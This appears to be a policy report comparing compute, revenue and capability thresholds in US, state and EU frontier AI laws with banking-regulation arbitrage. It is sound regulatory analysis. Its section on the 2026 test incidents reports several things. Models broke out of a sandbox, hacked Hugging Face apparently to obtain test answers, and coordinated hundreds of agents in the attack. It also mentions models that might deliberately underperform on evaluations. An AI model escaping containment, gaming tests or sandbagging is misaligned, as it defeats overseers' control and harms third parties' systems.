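Members of Congress have also proposed federal thresholds. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring government testing for models above a set amount of compute (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have restricted state AI laws for three years (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

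They introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill has three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

- A *frontier developer* is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or started to. It must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A *large* frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must publish a safety framework, register with the government and pay for an independent audit every year.
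- For a *very large* frontier developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. It must also let a licensed outside organisation assess its safety work continuously.

Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) puts about five companies in the top tier. It also explains that the bill has a spending test because the June draft tested only revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without any duties. The article calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence had raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

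The bill closes only part of that loophole. Such a laboratory would now count as a frontier developer, but the upper tiers apply only to developers that meet both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. It could spend $20 billion and still avoid an audit if its revenue were $50 million or less.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes a company's affiliates in the figures that determine its tier, so that it can't escape a tier by splitting itself up. But the bill defines affiliates as entities linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a subsidiary the company owns directly, which is presumably a drafting mistake.

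A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. This limit fits poorly with the bill's instructions to aim to cover the models that pose catastrophic risk and to account for more efficient algorithms. If developers learned to make equally dangerous models with 5 × 10^25 operations, the right response would be to lower the threshold, which only Congress could do. Canary Institute wants to reverse the power so that the Under Secretary can lower the threshold.

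The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target.

Trahan changed course after the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised bill that would let states keep rules that protect people more than the federal ones do (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The revised text was still unpublished at the end of November. Obernolte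 had not agreed to the changes. The bill expires when the new Congress meets in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Anthropic's draft and David Sacks's objection

Anthropic has given members of Congress its own bill. It builds on a June 2026 framework that covers companies training very large models if they have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)). Exceeding either amount is enough, unlike in the FRONTIER Act.

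David Sacks, a venture capitalist who chairs the President's council of science advisers, attacked the draft bill on X on 17 October. He began by asking whether 10^25 operations is still the frontier. He said some of the ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). In September he had argued that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down on their own if they were worried, without asking for evaluators to police competitors behind the frontier (Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026).

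Sacks is right that 10^25 is a low threshold by 2026 standards. At the rental price used above, a training run of that size costs about $14 million, and Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025. But if the bill keeps the framework's revenue and spending tests, a start-up above 10^25 would have no duties until it earned $500 million from AI or spent $1 billion on research in a year. Some start-ups will meet one of those tests, so his "eventually" is fair, though by then they would be large companies.

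Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Sacks invests in start-ups and Anthropic would benefit if compliance costs held back smaller rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company tries to do the opposite, and points out that many of the rules it has supported exempt firms with low revenue or spending (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)).

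Anthropic's draft bill may still change. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, described it as a translation of the framework for a few congressional offices and conceded that parts could be improved. He listed four main criticisms, and the compute threshold wasn't among them. The blogger thezvi reproduces Cimino's statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objects that the bill is weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act.

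### Capabilities, charters and signatures

Some proposals define the systems they cover by capability rather than compute. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of "superintelligence". The bill's criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)).

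Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing the companies instead. Her National AI Charter Act, which she released as an outline on 1 October, is modeled on the supervision of national banks. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Companies would have to seek reapproval every ten years.

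Jayapal's plan would avoid one weakness of American bank charters, since a company could not switch to a more lenient federal agency as Countrywide did. Deciding who needs a charter is harder. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the plan's outline doesn't define "AI company". A bank takes deposits, which is a fairly clear activity, but almost any software firm might say it builds or sells AI.

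Six companies signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Developers that didn't sign have no duties under the accord, however large their models are.

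### The rules compared

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | What counts | Who must comply | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Operations used in training | Companies training or planning such models | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25, or designation | Cumulative training compute; for designation, also capabilities, users and other factors | Providers in the EU market, including some that modify models | European Commission |
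| California SB 53 | 10^26; more duties above $500 million | Training and later modifications; annual revenue with affiliates | Frontier developers | Legislature, after yearly advice |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended) and Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California; Illinois adds audits | State legislatures |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 10^26, then two tiers by revenue and spending | Training and later modifications; 36 months of revenue and AI spending with affiliates | Frontier developers | Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only; otherwise Congress |
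| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 in the draft, by Sacks's account; $500 million or $1 billion in the framework | Training compute; annual AI revenue or research spending | The largest developers | Unsettled while the bill is a draft |
| Jayapal's charter plan | Being an "AI company"; Congress decides at $1 billion | Company value | All AI companies | Congress |
| White House accord | Signature | Nothing | Six named companies | The parties |

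Rules with the same compute threshold can treat the same company differently. Suppose three American companies have each trained a model above 10^26. The first, a software company, earns $600 million a year from AI and has spent $800 million on AI development in three years. California's heavier duties apply to it, but it would be only in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier. The second, a start-up, earns $100 million a year and spends $700 million. It would need a yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act, but it has only the lighter duties in California and would fall outside Anthropic's framework. The third, a laboratory with no revenue, spends $2 billion a year. Anthropic's framework would cover it, but it would have only basic duties under California's law and the FRONTIER Act.

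These differences matter for Trahan's plan to preserve state laws that are more protective than federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which laws qualify. California's law is stricter on the software company, while the FRONTIER Act is stricter on the start-up. A court would therefore first have to decide whether to compare the laws overall or company by company.

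## What AI activity those laws leave out, and whether the rules moved it there

All of these laws leave out some AI activity that could do serious harm. As in finance, developers may have moved it outside the laws' scope because of the rules (arbitrage), or it may have grown there for other reasons (drift). With AI there is also a third explanation, which is that lawmakers cut several kinds of activity from their own bills before passing them.

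### What training compute misses

Compute thresholds are a poor guide to the abilities of a distilled model, which is trained on a larger model's outputs. New York's original RAISE Act covered such models if the distillation cost more than $5 million. At $2 an hour per chip, that pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the usual American threshold of 10^26. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that since the March 2026 amendments, the law covers a distilled model only if it passes 10^26 operations on its own.

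When a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let the developer leave out the compute that trained the larger model, but not the compute it used to write private training data. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens, and a model with 30 billion parameters trains on them. Writing the text takes about 8 × 10^23 operations and the training about 1.8 × 10^23. The total is about a tenth of the European threshold, however much compute trained the larger model. However, the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so a developer's own distilled version may fall under the rules along with the larger model.

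Developers distil models because small ones are cheaper and faster to run, and they would do so without any law. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, contrasts this with the size thresholds for banks. Banks generally want to grow, so a size threshold works against their plans. AI developers were already trying to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them one more reason. Arbitrage is therefore plausible but very hard to detect. The article gives no example of a developer that cut its compute because of a law.

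The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a capable model with relatively little compute. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1. V3 matched or beat that model on most of DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek had commercial reasons to economise, but American export rules also limited the chips it could buy. Those rules may therefore have helped to produce a capable model that falls below the European threshold.

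Thresholds also exclude the compute a model uses when it runs. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a 500-token answer takes about 10^14. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as many operations and may solve a much harder problem. California and Europe do both count the training that teaches a model to reason.

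In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) attributes the move toward reasoning models to technical limits. Leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large training runs, and good training text was running short. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, because OpenAI had shifted effort to the later stages of training. No American compute threshold was in force that August, because Biden's order had ended and SB 53 had not yet been signed. Europe's duties had just begun, but GPT-5 was probably well above the European threshold of 10^25 operations anyway. OpenAI's use of less compute therefore looks like drift rather than a response to the rules.

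Large training runs have not disappeared. If Epoch's projection of more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030 is right, the thresholds will cover many ordinary models and still miss some capable ones. Europe already has this problem. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. According to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), an internal Commission note had listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission would need good criteria of this kind to identify a dangerous model trained with little compute.

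Several models working together raise a similar difficulty, because each law counts compute one model at a time. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes researchers who passed answers among six openly available models and beat GPT-4o on a test of chat quality. The result is little evidence about dangerous abilities, but it shows that a group of models can be more capable than its members. Harned also lists model merging, which combines the parameters of several models into one. The European guidelines have since addressed merging by adding together the compute used for all the merged models, but they have no such rule for separate models that cooperate. The European Commission has said that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates a model that underlies AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), but it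 calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers usually have better models than the ones they sell. They need time to test a new model, and they can use it to speed up their own research in the meantime.

The European duties fall on companies that place a model on the market, and the Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The guidelines narrow this exception by treating internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the Union. A model that only helps its developer's own researchers would probably still be excluded.

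California's law applies earlier, once a developer begins training. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer's safety framework to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of its internal risk assessments, by default every three months. But the public report on a new model is due only when the developer deploys it, and giving the model to another company for testing does not count as deployment.

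A California State Assembly analysis records that legislators narrowed an earlier version of the bill. They removed internal risk assessments from public disclosure, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators created these gaps, and developers did not have to change anything to benefit from them.

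A duty that begins at release gives a developer some reason to delay release. But so far, the ordinary reasons for keeping a model inside the company seem enough to explain why developers do it.

### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting the sandbox to the outside. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

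Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems (Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*). The test environments were supposed to be closed, but someone had misconfigured them. Meta disclosed a similar breakout.

The most likely law to apply was California's SB 53, which requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the definition's four parts require actual harm, ranging from an injury to a billion dollars of damage. The fourth part applies only when three conditions are all met.

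- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It is unclear whether OpenAI's models tried to hide what they were doing or simply used every available means to pass the test.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so this part is arguably met.
- The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy, since nobody was hurt and the losses were small.

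KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* instead reports that the statute expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the wording excludes only tests meant to provoke deception, which supports Arnold and Llerena's reading. Even so, an official from California's emergency services office said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would probably have had the same problem.

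Other parts of SB 53 still applied to OpenAI before release, assuming its models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. A large developer has to follow its published framework, including the parts on internal use, and failing to do so could break the law even if the incident was not reportable. But the state would need details of the incident to establish a violation, and it was relying on OpenAI to volunteer them.

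The position in Europe is less settled. Hardwareluxx, relaying a Euronews report, notes that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Experts therefore doubt that the Act applies, according to the report. A Commission official said it can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the OpenAI incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. The guidelines partly support the official's view, because they treat a model's life, and a provider's duty to manage its risks, as starting with the first large training run.

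The European duties were already in force in July, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before announcing them, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers it did not name, and some of the requests were about security and outside testing (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail but had not found that either had broken the Act.

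The laws cover less when a contractor runs the test. Under SB 53, the duty to report stays with the company that trained the model, and a testing firm that has trained no frontier model has no duties. The contractor's staff may be the first to see a breakout, yet the legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the European whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from contractors. But a report is of limited use if the Act turns out not to apply before release.

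General criminal law doesn't help much either. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that a foreign state that did the same thing on purpose would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law punishes intentional access, and OpenAI had not told its models to leave the sandbox.

There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic ran these tests in private to avoid a reporting duty, and regulators want safety testing before release. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once fought (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The request is partly self-interested, since a stricter law would bind its competitors too, but a company that depended on a gap in the law would not behave this way.

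### Smaller developers and open-weight models

Most of SB 53 leaves out smaller companies by design, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes. The legislature wrote into the Act that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

How soon a dangerous ability spreads depends partly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Once people have copied such a model, nobody can recall it. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind, on average. If a leading model gained a dangerous ability in January, an open-weight model from a developer with few or no legal duties might have it by April. The average is for general capability, so a particular dangerous skill could take more or less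 time to spread.

European law does not exempt open models that pose systemic risk, but the one-third rule exempts most companies that adapt one, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms.

Open models are spreading through drift, because developers publish them to win users and reputation, and customers choose them for their price and because they can run them on their own machines. This would become Goodhart's boundary problem if customers left the leading developers because rules had made those developers' models more expensive or less useful. Open models would then probably gain users soon after January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, or August, when European enforcement began, and gain most in the uses that the rules affected. There is little reason to expect much of this yet, since the laws mainly make developers assess risks and publish documents, which costs customers almost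 nothing.

### Chips designed to fit the export rules

The clearest case of a company designing around a technical limit on AI comes from US export controls. In October 2022 the government began requiring a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it passed both a processing score of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The processing score is roughly the chip's trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number.

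By November, Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, had a version of its A100 for China that was just as powerful but exchanged data more slowly. It later did the same with the H100.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence under the 2022 rule | Licence under the 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Required | Required |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | Not required | Required |
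| H800, for China | About 15,800 | 400 | Not required | Required |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | Not required | Not required until April 2025 |

The October 2023 revision dropped the connection test and tightened the limits on processing, including new ones based on a chip's performance per unit of area. For a chip as dense as the H20, the processing limit was 2,400, and the H20 came in just over 1% below it. The government had limited the arithmetic that matters most for training, and Nvidia put its effort into memory speed, which the limits did not measure. The H20's memory was faster than the H100's, which made the chip good at running models.

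The A800 passes the same test as the conduits' guarantees. It makes commercial sense only under the rule, because no customer would ask for a slower connection between chips. The timing also points to the rule, since Nvidia redesigned its products each time the limits changed.

Chinese companies also used chips in other countries. The rules controlled where Nvidia could ship a chip, but generally not who could rent time on it over the internet. Data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia took on Chinese customers. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to close this route by sorting countries into three tiers. Most were in the middle tier, where Caputo describes imports as limited to 50,000 advanced chips a year unless buyers met demanding security requirements. The Trump administration dropped the plan that May, before companies had to comply.

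American policy then changed direction more than once. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, which led Nvidia to write off about $4.5 billion, but relented in July. In January 2026 it began to consider, case by case, sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing score. Chinese officials had meanwhile discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. By 2026, sales to China depended more on decisions in Washington and Beijing than on whether engineers could design a chip that stayed under a published limit.

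Nvidia's response shows that a technology company can quickly redesign a product to fit a numerical limit, but it is only a partial guide to AI developers, who have much less to gain from doing so. Nvidia could not sell chips above the limit to China without a licence. A developer whose model is above 10^26 can sell it to anyone but must publish documents and report incidents, with a maximum penalty in California of $1 million for violations. Nvidia could also sell the slower chip in China and the full version everywhere else. A developer that trained a weaker model to stay under a threshold would have a weaker model in every market.

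### Looking for a developer that moved

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a developer training a smaller model, splitting up its company or changing its place of release to escape an AI safety law. The available evidence suggests that developers have not kept their models below the legal threshold. By mid-2025, about a year after Europe adopted a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. Bunching just below a threshold would be harder to see than it was with banks, because many developers keep their training compute secret.

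Moving AI activity to avoid these laws would often achieve little. California counts a company's affiliates when it measures revenue. New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a laboratory could not escape the law just by training elsewhere. A developer can keep a model off the European market by clearly excluding that market, but if another company builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, that company takes on the provider's duties.

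The nearest case is Meta, which announced in July 2024 that it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union. It blamed unpredictable regulation. Its licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 withheld the multimodal models from people and companies based there. But the dispute was mainly about data protection law and whether Meta could train on Europeans' posts. Also in July 2024, Meta released the largest Llama 3.1, a text model well above the AI Act's threshold, in Europe as well as elsewhere.

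The absence of cases is weak evidence because the laws are so new. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, New York's law has not yet taken effect, and European enforcement began only in August. Banks took far longer to build up the conduits. If developers start to move, Europe is the most likely place to see it first because the penalties there are higher. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger, so a developer with €10 billion in sales could be fined up to €300 million.

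## Which remedies from finance would work for AI rules

Developers gain less from moving if a law's trigger follows the danger closely. Most proposals use training compute, a developer's spending or a model's capabilities as the trigger, and each of the three has serious defenders.

### Compute, spending or capability

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for using compute as the measure for AI rules, though they accept that it is a crude measure of risk. Compute tracks how well a model predicts text, which tracks its capabilities, which track the harm it could do, and each link is loose. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a company that rents out chips can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. With any given method, using less compute also produces a weaker model.

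Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute only as a first filter. Developers above the threshold would notify the regulator and test their models, and the test results would determine which safeguards the law required. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested, reaches much the same conclusion.

Better algorithms make a compute threshold hard to update. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with half the compute, the regulator has to halve the threshold to keep covering it. But the same progress lets smaller firms train such models, so the lower threshold would also cover start-ups and universities. Heim and Koessler also advised counting only the main training run, because later training usually added about 1% to the total. That advice is now outdated, since developers put much more compute into the later stages than they used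 to.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company rather than the model. Its sample law applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Some dangers, such as a developer's failure to guard a valuable algorithm from spies, also have little to do with any one model.

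A developer might try to escape regulation by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the law already has tools against this, including common-control tests in banking and veil piercing, which lets a court look through a company to its owners. They also expect such attempts to be obvious, because so few firms work at the frontier. The conduits give some reason for caution, because banks kept nearly all the risk of vehicles they did not legally own.

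Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good answer to dangerous models from developers that spend far less than $1 billion. They think strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so they favor investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They still want special rules for the largest developers, because those developers are likely to encounter new dangers first.

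Of the three triggers, capability is the closest to the harm. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. But if a law applies only to developers that find a dangerous capability, developers have a reason not to look for one, which Ball and Ramakrishnan call a perverse incentive. Heim and Koessler add that a company could choose easy tests, and that a model might deliberately underperform.

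Requiring a test for every model would remove the reward for not testing, but it would be expensive, and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* warns that many start-ups could not afford it. The sensible compromise is to require tests only from developers above a compute or spending threshold, and to base their further obligations on the results. Those developers could then not avoid obligations by failing to test, but they could still test badly, so somebody independent would have to check their work.

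### Counting partners and their models together

After Enron, American accountants had to assign a vehicle to whoever bore most of its risk, regardless of who owned it. An AI statute could similarly add up the compute of everyone who works on a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes treating formal partners as one developer and counting the compute used to train a distilled model's "teacher".

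Suppose one company trains a teacher model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and its partner uses 4 × 10^25 to distil it. Each is below California's threshold of 10^26, but the total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the law would apply if their compute were counted together. California already combines the revenue of affiliates, but it does not seem to count a separate partner's compute.

This remedy stops working when the developers have no partnership. Casper and colleagues would let a developer leave models it downloads for free out of its compute count, since it often can't find out how much compute went into them. They suggest still counting any model the same developer released in roughly the previous six months, so that it couldn't publish a half-finished model and then leave it out.

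A conduit needed its bank's guarantee for as long as it sold commercial paper, so an accountant could find the connection in a contract. A distilled model does not depend on its teacher model after training, and the two models' developers may never have dealt with each other.

### The same rule for the same activity

Under this principle, an AI statute might impose the same duties on anyone who released a model that could help build a biological weapon, whether a start-up with a distilled model or a company with a large data centre. A firm knows when it is taking deposits, but a developer may not know what its model can do until it has trained and tested it. Such a rule therefore can't reliably govern the training itself.

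Rules that define the regulated activity by how people use AI cover too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that covered AI systems that materially influenced access to jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decided who saw the advertisement.

The principle is more useful when applied to a narrow act that a developer can recognise. For example, a law could forbid anyone from publishing a model's parameters after tests have found a specified dangerous ability.

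### Designating models below the threshold

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, points out that Europe already has this remedy. The California report notes that 10,000 registered business users are enough for a model to count as high impact in Europe. An American statute could give a regulator the same power, which would help in regulating efficient models such as DeepSeek's.

Timing is a bigger problem for AI than it was in finance. GE Capital had almost three years after its designation to make itself safer. A developer can't take back a model's parameters after publishing them, so designation after release comes too late for that model, though it can still affect the developer's next one.

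A court might also require an American regulator to assess how likely the danger is before acting, as the court did in the MetLife case. This would be very difficult for AI. Heim and Koessler consider risk estimates too immature to be the only basis for deciding whether a model needs safeguards.

### Duties that rise gradually

A bank's capital requirement grows with each loan, so one more loan makes little difference. LawAI observes that the characteristics AI laws measure are usually continuous too, with no clear change at any particular number. A law could therefore require developers to spend 1% of the cost of each training run on outside testing. Cutting a run's cost from $105 million to $95 million would then save $100,000 in testing. If the law instead required a fixed $1 million of testing for runs above $100 million, the same cut would save $1 million in testing.

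A gradual scale would also avoid creating a single threshold for everyone to watch, like the 30% one that hastened withdrawals from money market funds in 2020. But many duties, such as reporting an incident, are all-or-nothing. Legislators can more easily vary how often developers are audited or how strong their security must be.

The FRONTIER Act's tiers are a step in this direction, though they replace one jump in requirements with three smaller ones. A scale based on compute would still impose few requirements on a dangerous distilled model.

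### Measuring what lies outside the line

The Financial Stability Board surveys non-bank finance every year. An AI regulator could likewise test the best models below the threshold and publish the results. The California report suggests that platforms that host or run models could report downloads and users, since the developer of an open model often can't know who uses it. Casper and colleagues would add itemised accounts of compute and cost, and would have regulators revise the standards every three to six months.

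*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that Europe, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to verify reported compute or detect undisclosed training runs. In finance, by contrast, a supervisor can often compare two records of the same loan, because one firm's debt is another's asset.

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider has a second record of the compute used. Biden's executive order used this by requiring reports on large computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in about 29 days. But when a developer owns its chips, no cloud provider can confirm how much compute it used. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, which would make it harder to hide a run by misreporting only one of them.

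### When leaving would pay a developer

Like a bank, a developer gains from leaving only if it saves more than the cost of moving plus the value of any protections it gives up. For disclosure duties, the saving is small. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) cites an official estimate that the reporting rule proposed under Biden's order would take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. At $100 an hour, that is about $33,000 a year per company.

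Trade groups said this was far too low. The head of a crypto payments firm put the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500, but that range is better treated as a high guess than as an insider's estimate.

For a training run of 10^26 operations, computing alone costs about $139 million at the rental price used earlier, or $70 million on Heim and Koessler's 2024 figures. Even $815,500 is only 0.6% of the higher cost and 1.2% of the lower one.

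Fines add to the cost only if a developer expects to break the law, deliberately or by mistake. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*, or less than 1.5% of the cost of the cheaper run. A developer that saw a 5% chance in a given year of the €300 million European fine from the earlier example would face an expected cost of €15 million, enough to pay for a lot of legal restructuring.

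The developer also has to consider what it would lose by staying below a threshold. One that planned to use 1.02 × 10^26 operations would lose little by stopping at 10^26, just as a bank loses little by staying slightly under $10 billion in assets. But Heim and Koessler found that the compute used in leading training runs had grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that kept stopping at 10^26 to save $815,500 a year would have a quarter of its rivals' compute after one year and a sixteenth after two, and few developers at the frontier would accept that.

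Requiring a license or approval before release would give developers more reason to train abroad, mainly because of the delay. Suppose a model will earn $100 million a month for a year before a better one replaces it. Waiting three months for approval would cost the developer $300 million in revenue. If training abroad cost an extra 20%, or $28 million, and avoided the wait, the developer would train there.

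The developer would gain much less if the law applied to everyone who sold in the country. Suppose that country provides a fifth of the model's revenue. Waiting there would cost $60 million and leaving the market would cost $240 million, so the developer would wait.

If a developer has to wait three months to release a model, its customers might switch to a comparable one from a developer outside the scheme, since the best open-weight models take about that long to catch up. Disclosure duties create much less of this problem because they need not delay a release.

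The strictest regime that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, but do not endorse, resembles nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspections. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate for nuclear plants in which quality requirements make up 23% of what builders pay for concrete and 41% of what they pay for steel. If safety rules accounted for the same shares of the total cost of a training run, they would add $42 million to $97 million to a run that would otherwise cost $139 million. AI training differs from nuclear construction, so this comparison shows only how much more licensing could cost than disclosure.

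O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to make compliance cheaper by running tests, compiling reports and monitoring incidents. They suggest that some rules take effect only once software can do most of the compliance work. That would weaken the incentive to leave, especially for small firms, but the public would have no protection from those rules until then. Automating a developer's application would do little to shorten the delay unless the regulator could review it faster, and they recommend that regulators use automation too.

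### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

An AI developer that leaves a regulated market has no deposit insurance to give up, so nothing like a banking panic would bring it back under regulation.

Governments could create a benefit that developers would lose by leaving. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving the latest chips only to participants in a regulatory scheme. If outsiders had to use chips that did half as much work per dollar, a $139 million run would cost them $278 million. Membership would then save $139 million on each run of that size, more than the nuclear-style costs in the earlier example.

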